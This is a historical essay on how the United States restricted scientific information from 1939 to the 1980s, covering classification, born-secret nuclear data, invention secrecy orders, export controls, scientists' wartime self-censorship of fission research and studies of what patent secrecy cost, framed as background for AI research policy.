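# Scientific openness and national security in the Cold War, and what the precedents mean for AI

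## How the United States could restrict scientific information

From 1939 to the late 1980s, the United States repeatedly had to decide how much of its science to keep from its adversaries, first Nazi Germany and then, for the four decades after the war, the Soviet Union. The science ranged from nuclear fission to cryptography (the making and breaking of codes) and microelectronics. Officials made most of these decisions, but scientists made some of the earliest on their own, and judges took part in a few. A similar choice has now come up over research in artificial intelligence.

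All of these restrictions involve the same conflict. Science advances when researchers can read and criticize each other's findings, but publishing those findings also makes them available to a rival's scientists. Wallerstein (1982) gives an example in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*. After the Second World War, the government released some of the wartime results of the Radiation Laboratory at M.I.T., the main American center for research on microwave radar. Universities and companies in the United States and abroad gained enormously from them, and the Soviet Union also benefited.

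Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told a meeting of scientists in January 1982 that the overlap between technical information and national security "inevitably produces tension" between scientists, who want to publish, and a government that needs to protect certain information. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) pointed out that the controls that keep results from the Soviet military may also slow American weapons development, because they delay the flow of results to American engineers and can make it harder for universities to train new ones. The report found much to recommend "security by accomplishment" over "security by secrecy". This is a reasonable general preference, but deciding a particular case also requires knowing what is leaking, by which route, and what harm stopping it would do.

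### The instruments

Classification is the formal marking of information as confidential, secret or top secret. It is the strictest of the general controls because it shuts out everyone without a clearance, including Americans. It rests on presidential orders. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that these orders have the force of law until a later president replaces them. Before the Second World War only the armed services and the departments of War and State ran classification programs. In 1951 President Truman signed *Executive Order 10290*, which set minimum standards for the whole executive branch.

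By 1982 about 7,000 officials could classify information that had not been classified before, if they judged that disclosure could be expected to damage national security. The order in force that year exempted basic research "not clearly related to the national security". It applied only to information that the government owned, controlled or had paid someone to produce, so it did not cover a chemist's privately funded work. How well such limits protected scientists depended on the president. The Congressional Research Service, in *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, records the criticism that President Reagan's order of April 1982 widened the classifiable categories and told officials to classify when in doubt.

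A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, which an agency grants after an investigation. The holder must also need the information for the job. Compartmentalization is the strictest form of this second requirement, and gives each worker only the secret information that their task requires. Congress required the investigation by law for access to nuclear secrets. The Federal Bureau of Investigation reported on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the atomic program from the Army, decided whether to grant the clearance. After 1954 the Commission had two grades of clearance, Q for full access and L for material marked confidential.

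Nuclear information also has its own legal category. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data are secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, without any official having to classify them, a doctrine known as "born secret". The government can change their status only by releasing them. Quist points out that even a private citizen could originate Restricted Data and then, without a clearance, have no right to possess them. The citizen may have the idea but may not pass it on to anyone without authorization. Under the 1946 act, a person who did so with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. The power to release the data lay with the Commission and passed to the Department of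 Energy in 1977. Since 1954, the test for release has been whether publication would pose an "undue risk" to the common defense and security, and this test remains in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*.

A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose an invention and withholds the patent. The Commissioner of Patents issues the order, but the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* leaves the judgment largely to other agencies. If the government has a property interest in the invention, an order requires only that the head of the interested agency think disclosure might harm national security. For a purely private invention, the Commissioner first picks out the applications that look sensitive and shows them to the defense agencies. If one of these agencies concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the Commissioner must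 impose the order. An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. In wartime or a declared national emergency, it stays in force without renewal. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation. Wallerstein reports that in fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office sent defense agencies about 5 percent of more than 100,000 applications. It issued 243 new orders, about 40 of them on unclassified research, and renewed about 3,300 others.

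Export controls require a license to send listed goods or technical data abroad or to foreign nationals. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover arms. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies play a large part in both. Both sets of rules cover unclassified information and define "export" broadly. Under ITAR, for example, an American engineer who explains a listed device to a foreign visitor in an American laboratory has exported technical data.

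Taken literally, such rules would require a license for much of ordinary university life. EAR avoids this with general exemptions for published data, most academic teaching, and scientific information not directly and significantly tied to industrial production. ITAR's only exemption of much use to scientists is for data already published. In practice, few academics dealt with either system. According to the National Academies, the Commerce Department processed more than 71,000 applications in fiscal year 1981 and the State Department 35,800, mostly for goods. State Department officials guessed that five to ten of theirs came from universities. Nobody knew how many more universities would have submitted if professors had known the rules better.

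An American license requirement does not bind a Japanese or French manufacturer, so in 1949 Western governments set up CoCom, an informal committee that coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc. Its members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland. Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside it. Its decisions required unanimity and were not legally binding.

The government can also put restrictions in a research contract. A university can turn down the money if it dislikes the terms, and if it accepts, its agreement weakens any constitutional objection. In 1982 the Defense Department was considering a clause that would require prepublication review, meaning that researchers would submit their papers to a government agency before publishing them. The agency would have 30 to 60 days to object. Review can also be voluntary. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks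 codes for the government, had begun a trial in which cryptographers sent it their papers and it could request changes but not require them.

Finally, the State Department can refuse a foreign scientist a visa or admit the scientist with conditions. A committee that included the intelligence agencies advised it on exchange visitors from Communist countries. Courts rarely question a refusal, but officials seldom used this power to stop technical conversations because they had too many applications, knew too little about the applicants, and had not settled whether the risk of losing technology was a proper ground for refusal.

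Even with all these instruments, the government could not stop every paper it wanted to. A scientist with private funding, no clearance and no patent application might send a paper to an American journal. Classification would not apply, there would be no contract to enforce, and the scientist could decline voluntary review. Export controls might apply on a literal reading, but in 1982 the government was not using them against domestic publication, and Justice Department lawyers thought that doing so might often be unconstitutional. If the paper was about nuclear weapons, it might contain Restricted Data. Otherwise the government would have to ask a court for a prior restraint, an order that stops a publication before it appears. The Supreme Court had never approved one on grounds of national security, though a lower court had granted one in 1979.

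This gap mattered less while the government had a near monopoly on new knowledge of military value. By 1982 commercial firms were paying for much of the research in microelectronics and robotics, and the National Academies panel thought this was one likely reason for the new alarm in Washington.

### How a leak does harm

Showing that information got out is much easier than showing that it did damage. The same panel, usually called the Corson panel after its chairman, divided the process into four steps:

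1. An adversary tries to obtain the information.
2. The adversary obtains it.
3. The adversary absorbs it into its own technology.
4. The adversary's military strength improves as a result.

A leak does military harm only if all four steps happen, so harm is at most as likely as the least likely step. A country may steal plans for a machine it cannot build, or build the machine and find little military use for it.

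The National Academies panel, which had secret briefings from the intelligence agencies, found fairly extensive evidence that the Soviet bloc tried to acquire Western technology, and good documentation of isolated cases of significant loss. The evidence on absorption was fragmentary and mixed. Soviet weapons designers had weak incentives to innovate, and compartmentalization cut them off from one another, but the state gave military improvement a very high priority and may have overcome both problems. Unfortunately, the panel found only scraps of evidence on the last step, which matters most.

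Better spying might have helped a little, but most of the difficulty comes from what it takes to prove harm. An analyst has to trace a piece of information from its American origin, through some channel, into a particular Soviet weapon, and repeat this for enough cases to support a generalization. This is hard even for technology that moves between two American firms, where the analyst can interview everyone involved. It was harder in the Soviet case because some of the people involved were breaking the law and others worked inside the Soviet military.

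The conviction of a spy may establish the second step, but it does not establish that the adversary's weapon worked any better or arrived any sooner. A lack of known damage is also less reassuring than it looks, because evidence of damage would be scarce in any case. The panel acknowledged that its own failure to find harm from academic sources was open to varying interpretations.

The kind of information that leaks also matters, and the panel distinguished four kinds. Scientific theory travels in papers and conversation, as does news of who is working on what and how far they have got. A third kind is embodied in equipment and moves only when someone ships the object. The fourth is know-how, the practical skill of making something work. People learn it mostly by taking part and seldom write it down, so it moves when a visitor spends months working in a laboratory alongside people who already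 have it. Know-how was one of the main worries of American intelligence officials.

A restriction that works for one kind of information may be useless for another. For example, reviewing manuscripts does little to protect know-how, because manuscripts contain little of it, and a theory that Soviet scientists can already read in a Moscow library gets little protection from refusing someone a visa.

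### Timeline, 1939–1985

Most of these dates come from Quist and Wallerstein, and Wallerstein warned that he could not check the details of every event.

- February 1939: the physicist Leo Szilard starts asking colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission.
- June 1940: American scientists set up their own committee to review fission papers before publication.
- July 1940: the federal government begins to control exports.
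- August 1946: the Atomic Energy Act creates Restricted Data.
- 1949: Congress passes a peacetime Export Control Act, and Western governments form CoCom.
- 1951: Truman's order sets classification standards for the whole executive branch.
- February 1952: the Invention Secrecy Act becomes law. (Wallerstein dates it to 1951; the later date is the one in the U.S. Code.)
- 1954: ITAR begins, and a new Atomic Energy Act eases the release of nuclear information.
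- July 1959: the American and Soviet academies of science agree to exchange visitors.
- 1972: the two academies sign a new agreement as relations improve.
- 1976: a Defense Department task force urges the government to control know-how ahead of products.
- 1979: a federal court stops *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government drops the case after essentially the same information appears elsewhere.
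- February 1980: the State Department tells the organizers of a fusion conference that it will refuse visas to eight Soviet scientists.
- August 1982: after the Defense Department objects, authors withdraw more than 150 of 626 papers from an optics conference in San Diego.
- 1982: the Corson panel publishes its report.
- 1985: President Reagan issues the directive NSDD-189, which defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

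## Scientists' self-censorship and wartime secrecy, 1939–1945

Physicists were the first people to restrict nuclear research in the United States, though they had no legal power to do it. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, later said that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started the secrecy, and that the physicist Leo Szilard was mostly responsible (quoted in Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025).

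Szilard, a Hungarian refugee with neither a job nor a home in 1939, had been looking since 1933 for a nuclear chain reaction, in which one nucleus gives off particles that set off the same change in others. He feared that it would make a terrible explosive. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart, who reconstructed the story from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), found that leading British physicists considered secrecy alien and thought the chain reaction unworkable. The version Szilard then had in mind was in fact unworkable.

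In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium nuclei undergo fission, or split, when neutrons strike them. A chain reaction was possible if each split released enough new neutrons. He asked Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University as a refugee from Fascist Italy, to keep the matter secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent and thought it was cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume that a chain reaction would happen.

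### The appeal to Paris

The other person likely to find the neutrons was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris. Szilard's first approach to him was tentative. On 2 February 1939 he wrote that he might later send a cable, and that the letter was only meant to explain it. Some physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publication but had decided nothing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his fission work and a job for another refugee, and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

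The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked this on principle, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When he heard about the French paper, he concluded there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

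On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that the date of receipt protected their claim to a discovery, but the journals would delay printing until they were sure it would do no harm. Meanwhile manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promptly promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts but went along.

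Joliot refused. His final cable read: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now." His group had several reasons, according to Weart. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science, and the group thought a bomb was many years away. They expected that if they held back, others would publish first, making it harder for the group to raise money for work on nuclear power. The plan also seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, since neither Fermi nor Bohr had written in support. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already announced the French result, so the secret seemed to be out.

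In a letter later that month, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question. This is a strong objection to any voluntary scheme, because one outsider who publishes can take the credit from the members. Szilard's reply to such worries was that the outsider would also suffer, since the members could read his results and he could not read theirs. This argument holds only if the members stay silent after someone else has published, and Columbia was not willing to. George Pegram, the senior physicist there, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the papers went to print.

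Joliot had fewer competitors than he thought, though nobody in Paris could have known this. Weart found that only Columbia was then doing a similar experiment, so an agreement between the two laboratories might have kept the number of neutrons per fission out of print for a while. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four (the true figure is about 2.5). Two German physicists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to their War Office about it, and another German wrote to the education ministry. A British physicist alerted his government. Weart judged that the paper set off official research in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

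### How Breit's committee worked

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once the war began in September 1939, but those in neutral America carried on. Szilard tried on his own to limit publication there. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how a reactor might work, asked for a delay in printing it, and suggested in his covering letter that someone first make inquiries in Washington. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also proposed a fund to compensate young physicists, for whom not publishing was a sacrifice. The government's uranium committee took no action, and in April an admiral sitting in on a meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

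In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could undergo fission. This element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. Then the *Physical Review* of 15 June carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons, the first step of the process Turner had described. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. McMillan and Abelson had not realized that their work was relevant to fission, and a scheme that relies on each author's judgment cannot prevent this kind of mistake.

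Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed a more systematic approach, in which a committee would control publication. He made the proposal at a meeting of the National Research Council, a body of the National Academy of Sciences. The government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates it to April 1940, while Weart puts it at around the beginning of June. Both dates are before the neptunium letter, though the protests helped to settle the matter. Breit recalled in an American Institute of Physics interview, *Gregory Breit* (1975), that some of those present were skeptical. He said his group's official subject was isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium.

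The procedure had four steps:

1. An author submitted a paper to a journal in the usual way.
2. If the editor doubted whether to print it, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, the Princeton mathematician who chaired the parent committee.
3. Breit usually mailed the paper to all the members of his subcommittee. These were Pegram, Jesse Beams, Lyman Briggs, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner.
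4. The members judged whether it was safe to publish, and Breit told the editor. Harmless papers went to print. The committee held back the others and showed them only to a limited number of researchers.

Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note of thanks to the authors. None of the judges had an official clearance. Breit did not consult Szilard because, as Breit recalled, there was some prejudice against him.

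The journals kept this promise only after the war. In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, sent a group of withheld papers to press, including the one on the discovery of plutonium. APS News (2024) quotes him worrying that printing them might draw criticism.

The Smyth Report calls the arrangement very successful and congratulates the country's scientists on their complete cooperation. The report is the bomb project's own account, but Weart, who worked from the letters, also found that Breit had achieved total censorship of American fission research within weeks. German troops were overrunning France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan was also easier to enforce than secrecy had been in 1939, because it needed no agreement from Paris and nearly all important American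 physics papers went through Tate's office.

### Did the silence mislead Germany?

The best-known argument for the policy concerns graphite. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap and plentiful, while heavy water, the main alternative, was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found that it was very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the value, but he gave in after Pegram asked him too.

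In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg and got a discouraging result. The German project turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart suggested in 1976 that publishing the American value for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist later gave much the same account in his history of classification. In the usual version, the Germans erred by leaving air gaps between the graphite bricks and overlooking traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

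Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, dispute this. They argue that both sides used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which undermines all the wartime measurements, including the American ones. By their account, Bothe's graphite was too impure to use and contained more boron than any that Fermi considered. EPJ, which published the journal version, adds in its summary that Fermi got equally pessimistic results in the same month as Bothe. An exceptionally pure petroleum coke, found in Pennsylvania later in 1941, rescued the American effort. Not all specialists accept that the German graphite was useless, and an older reanalysis concluded that a reactor built with it could have worked.

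It is well established that Columbia withheld the value, that the Heidelberg test discouraged the Germans, and that they relied on heavy water. The claim that they relied on heavy water because Columbia withheld the value is much weaker. A published American result might have encouraged them to look for purer graphite, but they would still have had to find or make it. In the Corson panel's terms, they would have obtained the information without necessarily being able to absorb it.

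The silence also hurt America's friends. French scientists who escaped to England in 1940 favored heavy water, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks that seeing the Columbia measurement could have changed their approach too.

### Did the silence alert the Soviet Union?

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941, when most physicists moved to war work, and Flerov tried unsuccessfully to restart it. He then noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The New York Review of Books gives this account, drawing on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

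Historians accept that Flerov noticed the gap and wrote the letter, but they are much less sure that the letter mattered. The same review says it is unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself, and Moscow was also getting reports from spies. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, repeats a third-hand remark that the American physicist Herbert York attributed to Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific leader. Golovin reportedly said that the lack of any American response to Flerov and his partner's discovery had helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way.

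If the lack of fission papers did give the project away, censorship was only partly responsible. The Smyth Report notes that so many physicists soon went into war work that Breit's committee had almost nothing left to review. American journals would probably have published little about fission even without censorship. A steady supply of harmless papers might have hidden the gap, but few people were free to write them.

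The silence revealed far less than the papers would have. Flerov learned that a project probably existed, which was useful, but nothing about how to make plutonium. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts in 2015. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that she found limited or ambiguous success overall at best, though she thought the efforts probably helped later censorship to develop.

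### Compartmentalization and its costs

Voluntary review controlled what scientists published but could do little about what they said to each other. Breit himself came to think this was a problem. He supervised early work on the bomb but resigned in 1942, frustrated by slow progress and breaches of security, according to the Nuclear Museum. J. Robert Oppenheimer eventually took over his job.

By then the government was building its own secrecy system. Falcone notes in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) that the United States had almost no framework for secrecy before the 1940s and made one up as it went along. In March 1942 President Roosevelt authorized the Army to build the bomb and asked for "absolute secrecy". The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even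 the project's existence. They hid it from most of Congress, partly because they feared that lawmakers might cut off the money.

Early on, officials also used secrecy to control people. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the leading scientists on the project, because he had signed petitions it thought too radical. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, overruled the Navy. He reasoned that a scientist who already knew the subject might be less dangerous inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside and free to talk. He thought the government might one day have to bring in "practically every physicist in the country" who knew about fission.

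General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, relied on compartmentalization because the project was far too large for him to trust everyone in it. According to Vincent Jones's official Army history, *Manhattan* (1985), it employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944, most of them construction workers. Few of them needed to know what the plants were for. Security agents missed the spies inside Los Alamos, although Jones reports that they investigated more than 1,500 leaks of information, about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage.

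Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, was a partial exception to Groves's rule. Officials chose an isolated site because they thought secrets leaked too easily from universities. Most of the scientists wanted to talk freely once they were inside. Oppenheimer, the director, set out a compromise in a June 1943 memo. Wellerstein places it between the full exchange that the scientists preferred and the strict separation that Groves wanted. Trained scientific staff could discuss problems across divisions and attend a regular colloquium. This was useful because a difficulty in one group often depends on work in another, and a physicist who knows only his own task may not realize that someone in another group has the answer. It also meant that a spy with a staff badge could learn much more than one confined to a compartment.

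The clearest example of the harm the stricter rule could do comes from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Army enriched uranium. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war, described it in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Emilio Segrè, a senior colleague, visited the plant and saw workers moving large tanks of uranium solution. They planned to handle the enriched material the same way. The workers did not know what the uranium was for. The Army officers above them knew, and had been careful about the quantity of dry material, but did not realize that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water, because water slows neutrons down. The radiation from such an accident could have killed people in the plant.

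Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to sort it out. Feynman concluded that a list of rules would not be enough, because the engineers would meet situations that no list covered. He told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people running it knew how the process worked. The officer in charge asked for five minutes to think and then agreed. Feynman explained the physics, and the engineers began to redesign the plant. He told this story thirty years later and enjoyed storytelling, so the dialogue may not be exact.

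## Secret patents and what they cost

Feynman's story about Oak Ridge is one man's memory of one plant, and much of the evidence on the harm done by secrecy is similarly anecdotal. Patents are an exception. During the Second World War the Patent Office ordered thousands of inventions kept secret, and it released nearly all of them at once when the war ended. The paperwork survives, so researchers can measure what happened afterwards to the inventions and the firms that owned them.

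### How the wartime program worked

In July 1940 Congress revived a First World War program that let the Patent Office issue secrecy orders if disclosing an invention might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reconstructed the procedure from government archives.

An application went first to one of 65 examining divisions. If the examiner thought the invention was relevant to national defense, he passed it to a special office, where it could be read by technical staff from four agencies: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush directed. If any one of them recommended secrecy, the Patent Office issued an order. All four had to agree to lift the order early, which took two to six months, and one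 official admitted in 1945 that the natural tendency was to play it safe.

The inventor received a form letter that forbade disclosure, said examination of the application had stopped, and suggested offering the invention to the government. The inventor could not appeal. At first, an inventor who disclosed the invention could lose only the patent rights, but in 1941 Congress added up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors could get compensation only if the government used the invention and the Patent Office eventually granted the patent.

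By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed. The share was far higher in some fields. Among applications that eventually became patents, orders covered 61 percent of those on radar in the peak year, 62 percent of those on synthetic resins and rubber, and 71 percent of those on cryptography.

### Measuring the effect on later inventions

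On 30 August 1945 officials agreed to cancel the secrecy orders in bulk. The cancellation took effect on 30 November, with exceptions for inventions that the agencies wanted to keep secret. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear energy. Secrecy might therefore have lasted five years for an inventor who filed in 1940 but only months for one who filed in the spring of 1945.

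Gross used this difference. He found 8,475 of the secret applications, about three quarters of the likely total, in the files of three agencies. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most stayed secret. For comparison, he used other patents from the same technical class and filing year, including about 13,000 that officials had reviewed and cleared.

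A direct comparison of secret patents with open ones would be misleading, because officials picked out important inventions. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as they cited typical patents of the same class and year. On those figures alone, secrecy would appear to be good for an invention. Gross instead compared two gaps:

effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − open, filed in 1945) − (secret − open, filed in 1940)

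If officials applied the same standard throughout the war, their preference for important inventions affects both gaps equally and cancels out.

Among inventors and firms without OSRD contracts, a secret patent filed in 1940 was 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited by 1979 than one that officials had reviewed and cleared. A secret patent filed in 1945 was 6.4 points more likely to be cited than a cleared one. The total change of 12.9 points is substantial, given that about 86 percent of all such patents received at least one citation. Cleared patents showed no similar change.

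Patents kept secret longer received fewer citations from inventions filed three or four years after them, but the difference then faded, as one would expect if other inventors could not build on work they had never heard of and caught up once they could read it. Gross calls this early loss a "lost generation" of follow-on invention. He found no sign that secrecy caused people to forget the inventions permanently.

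This result calls for caution because the effect appears only after splitting the sample. Gross found no detectable effect for OSRD contractors, or for all patents combined. He points out that contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which is a plausible explanation.

Second, officials might have become choosier as the war went on, so that the secret patents of 1945 were better inventions than those of 1940 and received more citations for that reason. Gross found no sign of this in the officials' memos, and the share of reviewed applications that they ordered secret rose from around 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945. He also checked how often firms cited their own earlier patents. A change in quality should affect this rate, but secrecy should not, because a firm knows about its own inventions. He found no significant change, though the estimate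 is imprecise.

Citations are also an imperfect measure. The Patent Office began printing them only in 1947, and examiners rather than inventors chose most of them. They show that two inventions are closely related, but not that one inventor read the other's work. Gross therefore repeated the test with words that first appeared in wartime patent titles and got similar results, but fewer than 100 of those words came from secret patents.

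### Effects on firms, sales and disclosure

Firms also moved away from the fields where they had received secrecy orders. Gross studied owners with at least one pre-war patent and one secrecy order to see whether they still patented in the same field after the war. Relative to the early 1930s, the chance of patenting in a field in 1946–1950 fell by 27 percentage points more for owners whose wartime filings there were all secret than for owners with none secret. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Among owners with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, it was 67 points in 1946–1950. Large firms and OSRD contractors showed no statistically clear effect.

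These firms may have stopped inventing in the field, or they may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross leans toward the first explanation. He argues that large firms are best placed to switch to trade secrets, so if firms were only switching, the effect should be strongest among large firms. His argument is reasonable, but patent records alone cannot show which explanation is right.

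There is less evidence on commercial use. Gross searched five editions of the product catalog of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that were new to patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a given edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. This suggests that secrecy delayed sales by a few years, at least at Du Pont. Customers may have lost less than the inventors, because other firms may have sold substitutes in the meantime.

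Gross also found that the orders were effective at keeping the inventions out of public view. He tracked how often new words from wartime patent titles appeared in books scanned by Google. Before 1945, words from secret patents, which included "radar" and "penicillin", were no more common than words from other patents. After the orders ended, use of the other new words rose by about 0.06 per million words of text, while use of the words from secret patents rose by about 0.4 per million more than that.

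Some of the effect came from other wartime controls, since classification applied to many of the same subjects. The test also covers only what appeared in print, and a spy could have copied an invention's drawings even if the term for it never appeared in a book. The result therefore applies to only one way an adversary might have obtained an invention, and it cannot show whether the invention would have been useful to them.

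The study also cannot show how much invention the country lost overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the total damage was limited. But nobody knows how fast they would have grown without the orders, and Gross says that no firm conclusion is possible.

### The peacetime law

Some of the officials who ended the wartime program worried that a peacetime version might slow technical progress and lead inventors to conceal their work. Congress created one anyway with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The act kept the wartime penalties but added two safeguards, yearly renewal and a right of appeal.

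It also made compensation easier to claim, at least on paper. Under the U.S. Code, once an application is otherwise ready for a patent, the inventor can seek payment for damage caused by the secrecy order, even if the government never uses the invention. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the invention and all claims against the government based on it.

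The national emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950 suspended the yearly renewal of secrecy orders. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), found that the suspension lasted until March 1979. For 27 years, agencies could leave orders in place without reconsidering them.

The table gives the number of orders in force. The 1945 figure comes from Gross, and the figures for 1951 to 1978 come from the House committee. The later figures come from the Patent Office. The Federation of American Scientists (2018), a policy group, has published them, most recently in its table *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

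| Date | Secrecy orders in force |
|---|---|
| End of 1945 | fewer than 800 |
| Mid-1951 | 3,435 |
| End of 1958 | 6,149 |
| 1959–1978 | between 4,100 and 5,100 |
| 1993 | 5,909 |
| September 2018 | 5,792 |
| September 2023 | 6,155 |
| September 2024 | 6,471 |

### The committee's criticisms

The House committee complained mainly that Congress had never explained why the country needed invention secrecy in peacetime. Lawmakers had put the question off in 1951 and were able to forget it because of the emergency.

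The committee also thought that an agency head's opinion was too loose a standard for imposing a secrecy order, and it noted that defense agencies had delegated this judgment to subordinates. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate or whether the act was consistent with the First Amendment.

Private inventors, whom officials called "John Does", fared worst. An inventor with no government contract could either publish an idea and give up ownership of it, or apply for a patent and risk a secrecy order. The orders issued in 1978 to the computer scientist George Davida and to the Seattle inventors of a voice scrambler helped start the public dispute over cryptography.

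The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Since 1945 inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department, although the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders. The department had denied ten of the claims and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. The low number of claims could mean that most orders did little damage, especially since many covered inventions by the government or its contractors, but it is also hard to prove lost sales of a product that nobody may see. *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a guide by the law firm Sierra IP Law, describes *Constant v. United States*, a 1980 case in which the court accepted that lost financing and licensing could justify a claim. After a trial, the inventor still got nothing because the evidence of damages was too speculative.

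Secrecy orders could also outlast their purpose. In 1963 the Patent Office imposed one on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles that a Michigan company, Conductron, made for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles themselves were also classified, and by 1970 Conductron had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap. The Air Force faced a bill of around $650,000 to destroy waste tiles at various sites, and it declassified the tiles that September. The secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975, although Conductron had told the Air Force in 1970 that the material had commercial uses.

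### The defense agencies' case

The best argument for the system is that a patent has to explain how to make the invention, so an application may put into writing the kind of know-how that an adversary could not easily get from the product. In 1950 the Navy's patent counsel gave the example of an anti-fouling paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months instead of docking every six. He said he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy them to analyze and copy it "within any reasonable time", but a patent application "is a book which tells the complete story".

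The committee replied that the Navy later developed another anti-fouling paint, which gave protection for up to five years, and chose to sell it. The Navy took out three patents on such compounds, none of which was ever under a secrecy order, and signed up 24 licensees. This shows how much depended on an agency's preferences at the time, though it does not refute the counsel's argument, since the military value of a paint can change.

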